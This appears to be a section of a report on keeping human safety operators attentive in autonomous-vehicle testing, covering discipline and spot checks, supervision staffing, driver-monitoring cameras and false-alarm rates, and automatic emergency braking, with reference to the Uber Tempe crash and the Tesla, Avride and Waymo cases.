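### How discipline deters

A penalty's likelihood, speed and severity can all deter misconduct. Criminologists have generally found that likelihood matters more than severity, as Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of research on crime and punishment.

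For video spot checks, the likelihood is easy to calculate. If reviewers pick a share r of shifts at random, and an operator breaks the rule on n shifts, the chance that they catch the operator at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If 2% of shifts are reviewed and an operator uses a phone on 20 shifts, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This assumes that the reviewer always spots the breach. If the reviewer skims the footage and spots only half of the breaches, the chance falls to 18%.

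| Share of shifts reviewed | Caught within 5 shifts of phone use | Within 20 | Within 60 | Average number of such shifts until caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 70% | 50 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | 20 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% | 10 |
| 25% | 76% | over 99% | over 99% | 4 |

The last column matters most to other road users. At a 2% review rate, an operator who uses a phone every day works an average of 50 distracted shifts, or about ten weeks, before a reviewer sees it. Even if dismissal is then certain, it protects road users during those weeks only if the prospect of it deters the operator from using a phone at all.

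In theory, the threat of dismissal should stop operators from watching television on their phones during a shift. If losing the job would cost an operator $20,000 in wages, a 2% risk of dismissal has an average cost of $400 per shift, and an operator who did this calculation would leave the phone in a bag. Those who use it anyway probably think that nobody checks, or don't think about the risk at all, and in either case a harsher penalty changes little. Managers can do more by making the checks visible, for example by telling operators each month which of their shifts someone has reviewed.

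Severe penalties can even make punishment less likely. Operators who would report a friend's phone violation if the penalty were a day's retraining may keep quiet if the friend would be fired. Managers may hesitate for the same reason. Uber retrained half of the operators it caught, although the stated penalty was dismissal.

Reviewers can reasonably start with shifts worked at night, by solo operators, or by people who have gone unusually long without a takeover. They still need to check some shifts at random, because operators who learn what triggers a review can avoid it.

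How quickly an operator can be penalised depends on the organisation. Favaro and colleagues mention that many of Waymo's operators work for a transportation partner. When the developer holds the footage and a contractor employs the operator, any penalty has to involve both companies.

### Who supervises the operators

Checks take up supervisors' time, and a test fleet can easily grow beyond what its supervisors have time to check. Medrano's lawsuit against Tesla is mainly about this. According to Independent en Español, he alleges that the Houston operation grew from 15 operators to 38 and ran around the clock in three shifts. He also alleges that he was the only manager, although Tesla's own safety baseline was 15 operators per manager. He says he worked 60 to 80 hours a week.

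Campbell (2026) reports in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* that the manager's duties included auditing driving clips and going on weekly ride-alongs. At one hour per operator each week, the ride-alongs alone would take 15 hours with the smaller team and 38 with the larger. One manager also couldn't stay awake for all three shifts. As in Tempe, there would be a rule that a supervisor will check on operators, but too few supervisors to carry it out.

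The case also shows how hard it is to judge discipline from outside. Medrano lost his job in May 2025, after collisions involving his operators. He calls the dismissal retaliation for his warnings, while SlashGear reports that Tesla had given him an ultimatum over his performance. According to SlashGear, he also claims that Tesla then moved two team leaders from Dallas to help his successor. If so, Tesla replaced one manager with three people, which supports his complaint about staffing. The court scheduled a first pre-trial conference for 19 November 2026.

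AVSC's practice would not have applied to these tests in any case, because it does not cover driver assistance, even when the person supervising it is an employee testing unfinished software.

### Evidence on bans, reminders and coaching

Research on ordinary drivers suggests that a phone ban works for as long as people expect enforcement. New York banned hand-held phones at the wheel in 2001. Anne McCartt and Lori Geary compared roadside counts and found that use fell from 2.3% to 1.1% of drivers in the first few months but was back to 2.1% by early 2003. In 2010 and 2011, police in Hartford, Connecticut, ran several well-publicised waves of ticketing, and hand-held use fell from 6.8% to 2.9%. Under the same programme in Syracuse, New York, it fell by about a third.

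Reducing phone use does not necessarily reduce crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which US insurers fund, compared collision claims before and after hand-held bans in several states and found no reduction. Drivers may have switched to hands-free calls, or the change in behaviour may have been too small to show up in claims. Test operators have less reason than other drivers to be on a call, so a workplace ban on all phone use could reduce crashes more than these laws did.

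The evidence for coaching is stronger. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski (2011) studied two trucking companies that fitted cameras triggered by hard braking, swerving and similar events. After a four-week baseline, managers spent 13 weeks reviewing the clips and coaching the drivers. The rate of safety-related events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. The study had no control group, so part of the drop may have had other causes.

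A 2017 study by Jennifer Bell and colleagues covered 315 vehicles in trucking and oil and gas services over about two years and included a control group. In one phase, a light in the cab warned drivers about harsh manoeuvres. In another, supervisors also reviewed video clips with them. With coaching, the odds of risky driving fell to roughly half those in the control group. With the light alone, the odds were not significantly different from the control group's. Warnings seem to have little effect on driving habits if nobody follows them up.

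In the test-track experiment with the stationary car and the garbage bag, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes. The experiment had no group without reminders, so it can't show how much they helped.

None of these studies involved test operators, and the coaching results may not transfer to them. The cameras in the trucks saved a clip when the vehicle moved sharply, which often results from the driver's inattention. In a test vehicle, the ADS may drive smoothly while the operator watches a television show, so a camera with the same trigger would save no clip. The company would have to sample footage at random or select it by where the operator was looking.

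The closest evidence on test operators comes from Google's trial in 2012 and 2013, in which employees misbehaved despite the cameras. Google does not mention penalties or coaching in its account, so the trial is evidence against relying on cameras alone as a deterrent, but it does not show how much a company gains by acting on the footage.

Developers could settle the question with their own data by introducing coaching at some of their depots a few months before the others and comparing how often operators in each group looked away. The comparison would cost little because the cars already have cameras.

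### What companies did after recent crashes

After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber changed its operators, its rules and its vehicles. It laid off most of its operators in Pittsburgh and San Francisco within a few months, and Quartz reports that it planned to replace them with "mission specialists", who would have more technical training and help document faults. Uber advertised for people who could work "with little or no supervision", even though its own lack of supervision had contributed to the death.

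Avride mainly changed the vehicle. Its August 2026 recall report to NHTSA lists limits on the software and a new warning for operators, but does not mention discipline or retraining. The company may have taken such steps without publishing them. In May it told Quartz (2026) that it had made "targeted technical and operational mitigations" after each incident, and "operational" could mean new routes, retraining or other changes. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it said it would assess operational factors and existing safeguards as well as the software, so Avride may have to explain what it did.

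If, as Avride claims, the sideways manoeuvres left operators too little time to react, changing the vehicle made sense, because punishing the operators would not have protected anyone. For the crashes into stationary objects, where the operators had longer to act, it would be useful to know whether Avride reviewed the cabin footage and what it found.

After the January collision in Punggol, ComfortDelGro focused on its procedures, and there is no public report that it disciplined the operator. A penalty would have been hard to justify and might have been harmful, because it would have taught other operators to hesitate.

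### The Tempe prosecutions

Criminal prosecution is the most severe sanction available, and in the Tempe case prosecutors charged only the operator. The county attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County decided whether to charge Uber, because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with the company on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and recommended that the police investigate further what the operator could have seen.

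A Maricopa County grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, which Arizona law defines as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The prosecution showed that operators can face severe penalties, but such penalties are slow and unlikely, which weakens their deterrent effect. The sentence came more than five years after the crash. An operator who looks at a phone on a given night will almost certainly not kill anyone, and without a death there would probably be no charge. An operator who is not deterred by a 2% chance of dismissal next week is unlikely to be deterred by a tiny chance of prosecution several years later.

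The decision not to charge Uber matters more for the choice between rules and engineering. The operator could have put down her phone, but she couldn't have turned the Volvo's automatic braking back on or put a second person in the passenger seat. The people who could have done those things faced no criminal penalty, though they had other reasons to change, including the loss of nine months of road testing. Because the operator's case ended in a plea, no jury heard the argument that the company had put her in a situation where a lapse was likely.

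One defence of the outcome is that criminal law deals with individual acts, and the operator's were easier to prove than a crime by a corporation. That is a reasonable explanation of the charging decisions, but it also makes them a poor guide to which safeguard would have saved Elaine Herzberg.

### Wilful misconduct and involuntary lapses

The best argument for rules is that a company can adopt them immediately. A phone ban costs almost nothing and takes effect at the next briefing, whereas Uber needed about nine months to make Volvo's automatic braking work alongside its own system. A company that discovers a problem can add a second person to the next day's shifts or cancel them.

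Some misconduct also calls for discipline, whatever equipment the car has. An operator who deliberately puts a phone where the camera can't see it may look for ways around an alarm too. A company that keeps that person at the wheel would be accepting a known risk. Engineering controls also depend on rules that forbid operators from covering the camera and engineers from switching off the brakes.

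But rules do little to prevent involuntary lapses, because operators do not choose to have them. Favaro and colleagues aim Waymo's framework mostly at these lapses. Its twenty countermeasures fall under five headings, none of which is discipline: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time assessment of vigilance, extra tasks to keep operators engaged, and adaptive scheduling.

Penalties can even make such lapses harder to manage, by giving a drowsy operator a reason to say nothing and keep driving. AVSC wants operators to feel free to stop whenever they need to, and points out that US law counts short rest breaks as paid working time. A company can go further by promising not to penalize anyone who asks to end a shift early, and by reserving dismissal for operators who chose to look away.

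## Driver monitoring: detecting inattention and responding to it

An operator who feels drowsy can ask to end a shift early, but drowsy people often don't notice their drowsiness. A camera pointed at the operator's face can detect some signs of drowsiness and trigger an alarm within seconds. How well this protects against accidents depends on how reliably the software recognises a lapse and how the vehicle or the company responds.

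### From a camera image to an estimate of attention

Most driver-facing cameras use infrared light, so they work in the dark. Software finds the face in each frame, marks points such as the corners of the eyes, and uses their positions to calculate which way the head is turned. More capable systems also track the eyes and use both measurements to estimate the driver's gaze region, such as the road ahead, a mirror, the instrument panel or their lap.

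The software tracks the eyelids separately. A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the share of time over a minute or more when the eyelids are at least 80% closed. If an operator's eyes are that far closed for 9 seconds out of 60, PERCLOS is 15%. Ordinary blinks are too short to add much, but slow blinks raise the figure quickly.

Head direction is a poor substitute for gaze. Testers following Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) therefore perform glances using both "owl" movements, in which the head turns towards the target, and "lizard" movements, in which the eyes do nearly all the moving. The 2023 Sydney study of safety drivers tracked only the horizontal angle of the head, so a person looking straight down at a phone in their lap could count as facing the road.

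Gerling Konrad and colleagues scored operators' attention to nearby road users by giving full credit for vehicles and pedestrians close to the direction of the head and half credit for those slightly further to the side. This standard is more demanding than "eyes forward", because an operator who stares straight ahead at a busy junction scores badly. But the software only counts road users that the vehicle's own sensors detect. If the vehicle misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian is left out of the score, so the score is least useful when safety depends most on the operator. The researchers also analysed their recordings afterwards and had no independent judgement of who was attentive, so the study provides no detection or false-alarm rate.

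### Why steering-wheel sensors suit test vehicles badly

Many production cars infer drowsiness from how the driver steers. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, describes this method as generally less accurate than cameras and typically limited to speeds above those of city driving. The method has a more basic flaw in a test vehicle, because the ADS does the steering. The review cites an earlier one for NHTSA that ruled the method out for partly automated cars for the same reason.

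Other sensors detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel by measuring touch or turning force. Operators who hold their hands just above the wheel, as Uber required, would fail such a check while doing their job correctly. If the vehicle treats force on the wheel as a takeover, applying force to pass the check would switch the ADS off.

| Sensor | What it measures | Main weakness in a test vehicle |
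|---|---|---|
| Steering pattern | The driver's small corrections | The ADS makes the corrections |
| Wheel touch or force | Hands on the wheel | Hands can be on the wheel while the eyes are on a phone |
| Camera, head only | Direction of the face | Misses glances made with the eyes alone |
| Camera, eyes and eyelids | Gaze region and eye closure | Dark glasses or a blocked lens; cannot detect a wandering mind |
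| Watch or wristband | Heart rate, sweating | Accuracy on the road is unknown, and the operator has to wear it |

The American Automobile Association compared camera-based and steering-wheel-sensor monitoring in four production cars in 2022. When test drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked down, the cars with cameras warned them about 50 seconds sooner than the cars with steering-wheel sensors. At 39 mph, a car travels nearly 900 metres in that time.

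### How long to wait before sounding the alarm

Operators have to look away from the road ahead to check mirrors, side streets and displays, so the software must allow some glances. Euro NCAP's procedure lets a manufacturer set the limit for a single long glance between three and four seconds. Eyes closed for one to two seconds count as a microsleep, and eyes closed for three seconds count as sleep.

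A driver reading messages may look up every second or two and never exceed the limit for a single glance away from the road, so carmakers also add up the time spent on repeated short glances. The total resets only after the driver has watched the road for a minimum period.

A one-second difference in when an inattention alarm sounds can determine whether the operator stops the car in time. In Tempe, the operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An alarm after three seconds would have left her three seconds to respond, in which a car at 44 mph covers about 59 metres. An operator who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 57 metres to stop, so she might just have avoided the collision. An alarm after four seconds would have left her two seconds, and the same response would have reduced the impact speed only from 39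 mph to about 35 mph.

An alarm would probably have helped more earlier in the drive. It would have gone off each of the seven times the operator took a longer look down in the last three minutes, while nobody was watching the video from Uber's camera.

The exceptions to a warning rule matter as well as its threshold. Subaru's DriverFocus, a camera system for production cars, suspends its distraction warnings while the turn signal is on, because drivers look sideways when they change lanes. In a test vehicle the ADS operates the signal, so the same exception would suspend the warnings just as the vehicle began a manoeuvre that the operator needed to check. A developer would have to write different rules, such as one that sounds an alert if the operator doesn't look at the mirror before each lane change.

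### What Euro NCAP tests in production cars

Euro NCAP's procedure applies to cars on sale to the public, and developers do not have to put their prototypes through it. It is still a useful, detailed public account of how to check a monitoring system.

In Euro NCAP's tests, a tester drives at 20 to 80 km/h on a track, looks at a set location or closes their eyes, and records when the warning comes. Euro NCAP chooses the locations at random from those the manufacturer claims to cover. In each test the tester also wears a randomly chosen accessory that may hide part of the face. The tolerance is 0.2 seconds for warnings about long glances, microsleep and sleep, and two seconds for warnings about phone use and repeated short glances. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the tester blocks its view with a hand on the wheel for at least ten seconds.

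Euro NCAP also considers false alarms. The tester records every irrelevant warning on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points if drivers would find the system seriously annoying.

However, testers act out the lapses on the track, for example by closing their eyes. They can't make themselves drowsy on cue, so Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's technical file for drowsiness and reserves the right to investigate. Testers also normally drive with adaptive cruise control and lane centring switched off. A good result therefore shows that the camera recognises a specified glance by someone who is driving, but not how well the system would recognise fading attention in someone who has supervised an ADS for two hours.

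### From an alert to a stop

The response can grow stronger if the first warning fails. For drowsiness, DriverFocus starts with one beep and a suggestion to take a break, then beeps five times, and finally beeps until the driver's eyes open. Waymo's system for its test operators may use a tone, a vibration under the seat and a flashing light, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022). It can also send live video to people elsewhere, who judge the operator's condition.

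Remote staff can tell a yawn from the start of sleep better than a simple threshold can, and they can call the operator or end the shift. They respond too slowly to help when an operator glances at a phone, which may cause a crash before the video has opened. At a 2023 workshop that McKerral describes, participants planned separate responses for distracted and drowsy drivers because the two states may need different handling. A distracted operator needs an immediate prompt to look up, but a drowsy one may open their eyes at the same prompt and close them again a minute later. For a drowsy operator, it is more useful to park the vehicle and bring in a replacement.

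Waymo's experience suggests that relying on a colleague in the passenger seat to monitor the driver is no simpler than using a camera and a control room. Favaro and colleagues report that the second operator sits to one side, facing forward, without a clear view of the first operator's face, and may be busy with other work. Operators were also reluctant to report a friend, took pride in not looking tired in front of each other, and timed their breaks to suit their partner. Some assumed they were fine until their partner said otherwise. A second person can still catch errors on the road, but Waymo treats that person as only one layer of protection against fatigue.

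If the operator does not respond, the vehicle has to intervene. Euro NCAP gives credit to cars that do this. Its tester checks by keeping their eyes closed for at least 13 seconds, or looking at their lap for at least 14, until the car has finished intervening. A car at 39 mph covers about 225 metres in 13 seconds, so it would be safer for the car to slow down well before the final step.

In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) proposed software that continuously classes the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, then selects a combination of alerts and a speed. The aim is to balance crash risk against driver annoyance and lost progress on the journey. Even with two kinds of alert and two speeds, there are more than 100 trillion possible sets of rules, so the researchers use an algorithm to search for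 good ones. The search depends on knowing how quickly people regain or lose attention under each alert, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to estimate.

Their design is for cars that can stop themselves safely if the driver never responds, and they accept errors in the attention estimate for that reason. In a prototype, the stopping function may itself be under test, so a developer who wants the camera to trigger a stop must first show that the function works.

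The camera can also make the car's other protections react sooner. Euro NCAP checks whether a car warns of a collision or brakes automatically sooner when the driver is not looking at the road, and expects this change to take effect within one second of the driver looking away. The change doesn't disturb the driver unless the car detects a possible collision.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the software checks the operator at regular intervals. It detects 90% of cases of inattention (its sensitivity, s) and wrongly flags 2% of checks on an attentive operator (its false-positive rate, f). The chance that an alert is correct also depends on b, the share of checks at which the operator is inattentive:

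$$P(\text{inattentive} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With b at 5%, this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019), or about 70%. With b at 1%, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%.

| Operator inattentive | Correct alerts per 10,000 checks | False alerts | Lapses missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 900 | 180 | 100 | 83% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 50 | 70% |
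| 1% | 90 | 198 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 1 | 4% |

When a monitoring system cuts inattention from 5% to 1%, genuine lapses become rare but the number of false alerts barely changes, so the system will seem less trustworthy to operators. With one check every ten seconds, an operator who is inattentive 1% of the time gets about seven false alerts and three correct ones an hour. After a few weeks, that operator may start ignoring all of them.

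The software could wait for two positive checks in a row before alerting. If errors were independent, this would cut the false-positive rate to 0.04% and the sensitivity to 81%, and about 95% of alerts would be correct. In practice the errors often repeat, because the low sun or glasses that caused the first error are still there at the second check. A car at 39 mph also travels 174 metres during the ten-second wait for confirmation.

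Remote reviewers reduce this trade-off for drowsiness. If they dismissed nine in ten false alerts and confirmed every genuine one, 82% of the alerts that reached a manager would be correct even at a 1% rate of inattention. The operator would still hear the false alarms unless the system delayed its alarm until a reviewer had checked the alert.

### What drivers and fleets report

There are few independent measurements of driver monitoring systems' accuracy on the road. Deans and colleagues found none for the systems that fleets fit to existing vehicles, and no standard test for them. The maker of Guardian, one such system, claims a 93% reduction in fatigue-related events and a 68% reduction in distracted driving, but doesn't explain how it defines or counts them.

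The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with DriverFocus. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, report that 97% of those who used it had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 37% a drowsiness alert. Of those who had received a drowsiness alert, 81% said it had gone off when they were not drowsy, and 12% when they were about to fall asleep. The calculation above predicts this pattern for a rare condition, though people are also poor judges of their own drowsiness.

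Drivers' complaints do not measure the false-alarm rate. When asked what they had been doing when an alert seemed wrong, 37% mentioned using or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is distraction by most definitions. Only 9% thought the system had failed to warn them when it could have, but a distracted driver may not realise that a warning was due. The sample was unusual, since only 1.7% of the owners Subaru contacted completed the survey, and most were men over 60.

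The evidence is better on whether drivers respond to feedback. Donmez, Boyle and Lee (2008), in *Mitigating driver distraction with retrospective and concurrent feedback*, tested 48 young drivers in a simulator. Some received a report on their distraction after each drive, some received the report and live warnings, and some received neither. Both kinds of feedback made drivers quicker to release the accelerator when the car ahead braked, but only the combination led to longer glances at the road.

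Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied commercial drivers in *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*. Alarms in the cab were associated with about 66% fewer fatigue events than silent monitoring. When the employer also received the alerts and followed them up, the reduction was about 94%. One of the researchers worked for the company that made the device. The device also counted the events, so a driver who learned to hide from the camera would have appeared to improve.

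### Crashes that monitoring could address

IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* links distraction and drowsiness to almost 4,000 US road deaths in 2023. Cox and colleagues give the official figures as 3,275 deaths in crashes affected by distraction and 633 in crashes involving a drowsy driver. Police find both causes hard to confirm after a crash, and other research puts the true numbers at about three times the official count for distraction and nine times for drowsiness, or roughly 16,000 deaths a year in total.

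These figures describe the size of the problem, and monitoring would prevent only part of it. To prevent a death, the camera has to detect the lapse, the driver has to respond, and there has to be enough road left to avoid the crash. If each condition were met 70% of the time, monitoring in every vehicle would prevent about a third of the deaths. In the IIHS survey, 19% of users believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash, which is encouraging but can't be checked because the survey did not measure crashes. None of the figures separates out test vehicles, whose operators face different temptations and much longer periods of passive watching.

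### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Some test-track drivers crashed while looking straight at the object ahead, so a gaze alarm would not have sounded. Favaro and colleagues argue that an assessment of engagement should include whether the person understands the need to act, as well as where their eyes and hands are.

DeepTake, the neural network in the design by Calinescu and colleagues, attempts something closer to this by using eye movements, heart rate, sweating and vehicle data to predict how a driver would respond to a request to take over. It was 96% accurate on whether the driver would respond, 93% on how quickly and 83% on how well. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one outcome is common. If 96% of drivers in a dataset respond, a program that always predicts a response is 96% accurate but never identifies the drivers who won't. DeepTake's predictions also assume that the vehicle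 requests a takeover, which a prototype that has failed to detect a pedestrian would not do.

Attention may not be enough in any case if the vehicle swerves suddenly, as a TuSimple truck did in Arizona in 2022.

### How people adapt to monitoring or defeat it

Some drivers have hung weights on steering wheels to imitate the pull of a hand. Cameras are harder to fool, but sunglasses can block their view of a driver's eyes. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) describes a driver who appeared to be asleep while their Tesla drove itself over a Canadian mountain pass. The driver's sunglasses hid their eyes from the cabin camera, and the car reportedly fell back on checking for force on the steering wheel. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old whose Tesla hit a patrol car in California told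 the authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode. His account does not establish whether the car failed to detect that he was asleep or warned him without success.

Developers can choose how a monitoring system responds when it can't see the driver's eyes. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, will not switch on unless its camera detects the driver's head and both eyes, and it becomes unavailable if the camera loses them. A developer could apply the same rule to test vehicles at little cost, by giving operators suitable glasses and not starting a test until the camera has a clear view. If the camera loses that view during a drive, the ADS should alert the operator and then slow the vehicle gradually. This is safer than simply switching off, because the operator who would have to take control may be asleep.

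People also learn the timing of a monitoring system's warnings. In a study IIHS published in 2024, 14 people drove Teslas with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles. They learned to respond to the car's attention reminders quickly enough to avoid stronger warnings, and kept doing other things between reminders. Test operators with a three-second limit could likewise look away for 2.9 seconds at a time. A company can make this harder by counting repeated glances and reviewing operators who often come close to the limit, even if they never exceed it.

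Honest operators may also become less vigilant. Some at Waymo waited for a partner to point out their fatigue, and they could come to rely on an alarm in the same way.

### Privacy and labour objections

A camera that films an operator's face all day collects more than safety requires, and the same equipment can easily serve other purposes. DriverFocus, for example, also uses facial recognition to adjust the seat and mirrors for each registered driver. An employer could use the footage to study an operator's moods or conversations, or to look for grounds to dismiss someone who complains.

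The most practical reply is to keep less data. At least one commercial unit detects closed eyes and sounds its alarm with no internet connection, so a basic alert does not require uploading or storing video. Remote reviewers do need footage, but a company can limit it to a few seconds around each alert, delete the clips after a fixed period and agree with operators in advance what managers may use them for. Investigators need a longer recording after a serious crash, and it may also protect the operator by showing that they were watching the road when the ADS failed.

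Accuracy is also a labour issue, because the software makes more errors with some operators than with others. Deans and colleagues list skin colour, narrow eye openings, glasses and facial hair among the factors that can interfere with cameras, and the manual for one device excludes people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. If the software wrongly flags a particular operator in 6% of checks instead of 2%, and that operator is inattentive 1% of the time, only 13% of their alerts are correct. A manager who ranks staff by number of alerts would then rank some operators as less attentive because of their facial features. Testing the system on each operator before relying on it would reveal the problem, and a human should view the clip before any penalty.

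Karen Levy, a sociologist who studied electronic monitoring of American truckers for her book *Data Driven* (2022), objects that monitoring treats fatigue as the individual driver's failing, when its causes include how the industry pays drivers and organises their work. The same could happen in vehicle testing if a company responded to drowsiness at 3 a.m. by warning the operator without changing the night shift. But alert records can also expose a bad schedule if someone compares them across shifts and routes as well as operators. Waymo's framework includes changes to shifts, breaks and tasks to address such problems.

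Real-time detection of inattention is justified, despite operators' legitimate interest in privacy at work, because people crossing the road in front of a prototype have not agreed to depend on an unmonitored operator. This is a much weaker justification for keeping months of video or searching it for unrelated misconduct.

### Is monitoring only faster discipline?

For deliberate phone use, a camera with an alarm does largely what a supervisor with a video archive does, only sooner. An operator who chooses to watch a show can ignore the chime, or look up for as long as necessary and then return to the screen. The chime works on that person mainly because a report may follow, as it did in the system Uber introduced after the crash.

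The claim fails for microsleep, because a dozing operator isn't weighing the risk of punishment and a loud alarm can wake them whether or not a manager hears of it. The commercial-driver results support this, since in-cab alarms were associated with a large drop in fatigue events before employers began following up. Bell and colleagues' earlier finding that a warning light alone had no significant effect on risky driving suggests otherwise, but their light responded to harsh manoeuvres, which are largely habitual.

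A quick response also matters because an alarm can interrupt a lapse in attention, which a later penalty cannot do. If the camera can also slow the vehicle or make its brakes react earlier, that protection works even while the operator is asleep.

Discipline and coaching are still useful alongside the alarm. In Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022), Favaro, who leads Waymo's work on safety research and best practices, said that monitoring cameras can help but that technology alone is not the solution. The commercial-driver study fits her view, because fatigue events fell most when employers also acted on the alerts.

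## Automatic braking, manoeuvre limits and fallback to a safe stop

A monitoring camera can trigger a response when an operator falls asleep, but it helps little when the operator is awake, sees a pedestrian and trusts the car to stop. Other engineering controls respond to the road or the state of the vehicle, so they do not depend on the operator noticing the problem.

| Control | Trigger | Action | What it cannot catch |
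|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | A predicted collision a few seconds away | Sounds an alert | A hazard that the operator is too slow to avoid |
| Independent AEB | An imminent collision | Brakes hard | Objects its own sensors miss; impacts from behind |
| Speed limit in software | The ADS requests a speed above the cap | Holds the vehicle at the cap | A collision at a permitted speed |
| Manoeuvre limit | The ADS plans a forbidden turn, or steers too sharply for its speed | Blocks or reduces the command | Driving straight on towards a pedestrian |
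| Engagement check | Somebody tries to switch on the ADS | Refuses while any condition fails | Faults that arise later |
| Redundant computing and braking | The main unit stops working | Hands control to a backup | A mistake that both units share |
| Fallback to a minimal risk condition | The vehicle cannot safely continue | Pulls over or stops | A danger that the software does not recognise |

The collision warning gives the weakest protection because it still depends on the operator to respond, as does the alert Avride added after restricting its software.

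### When automatic emergency braking has to commit

AEB measures the distance to an object ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. It reacts almost at once, so unlike an operator it needs only enough time to brake. With braking at 7 m/s², it must start braking at least 0.8 seconds (9 metres) before impact to avoid a stationary object at 25 mph, 1.4 seconds (29 metres) at 45 mph and 2.1 seconds (60 metres) at 65 mph. Waiting until the last moment gives the system the best evidence that the danger is real, but at higher speeds it must decide to brake earlier, when the object is further away and a pedestrian still has time to step back.

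To back up an ADS, AEB also needs its own sensors, processor and connection to the brakes. Otherwise the error that keeps the ADS from braking may disable AEB too.

### How much AEB reduces crashes

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. The partnership's 2025 study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB) ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than those without it. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55.3%. The overall reduction rose from 44% with older versions of AEB to 53% with newer ones.

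The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used quasi-induced exposure, which compares crashes that AEB should prevent with control crashes that it should not affect. If cars without AEB have 1,000 rear-end strikes for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with AEB have 510, AEB has apparently prevented 49% of the strikes.

The data show whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash. Cars with AEB switched off therefore count as equipped, which probably makes the system look less effective than it is when on. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so the 49% includes crashes that drivers avoided by responding to the warning, a benefit that a sleeping test operator would not get.

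Insurance data show a smaller effect. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with AEB. The two results are compatible, because such claims also cover collisions at junctions and in car parks. If about a quarter of claims came from rear-end strikes, halving those strikes would reduce all claims by roughly 13%.

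AEB is less effective at protecting pedestrians. PARTS found 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. Its estimate for fatal and serious crashes was a 10.0% reduction, but there were too few cases for this to be statistically significant. The earlier *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) reports a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes overall, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The two estimates may differ partly because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom a system designed for pedestrians may not recognise.

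Performance in the dark has improved since then. In track tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA), cars avoided none of the night-time collisions with a pedestrian dummy in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. High-visibility clothing helped some cars but caused others to stop detecting the dummy. AAA tested only four cars in 2025, and Carscoops reports that one of them, a Toyota Camry, avoided every night-time collision. If each car made the same number of runs, the other three avoided fewer than half of theirs. A developer therefore needs to test the AEB on its own model of car, with dummies dressed in different ways.

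Newer cars also outperform older ones at higher speeds. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a tougher, higher-speed test. The test covers collisions with the back of another vehicle, so a good rating is weak evidence of how well a car brakes for pedestrians at the same speeds.

These road statistics all describe AEB as a backup for human drivers. People often run into the car ahead because they are not looking. An ADS may instead fail because an object is unusual, and the AEB may have trouble with the same object, so the 49% reduction is a poor forecast for a test fleet. A developer could get a better estimate by replaying its own system's failures through the AEB and counting how many it would have caught.

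### Why developers suppress or disable braking

Two braking systems can conflict, as Uber and Volvo found when their radars interfered with each other and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Even when both systems work properly, an ADS may plan to steer around a stopped van while the AEB, which has no access to that plan, brakes for the van. Braking uses tyre grip that the car also needs for turning, so a car that brakes hard in the middle of a swerve may fail to complete it.

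The simplest way to settle such conflicts is to apply the stronger of the two braking commands, but the car then brakes for false alarms from either system.

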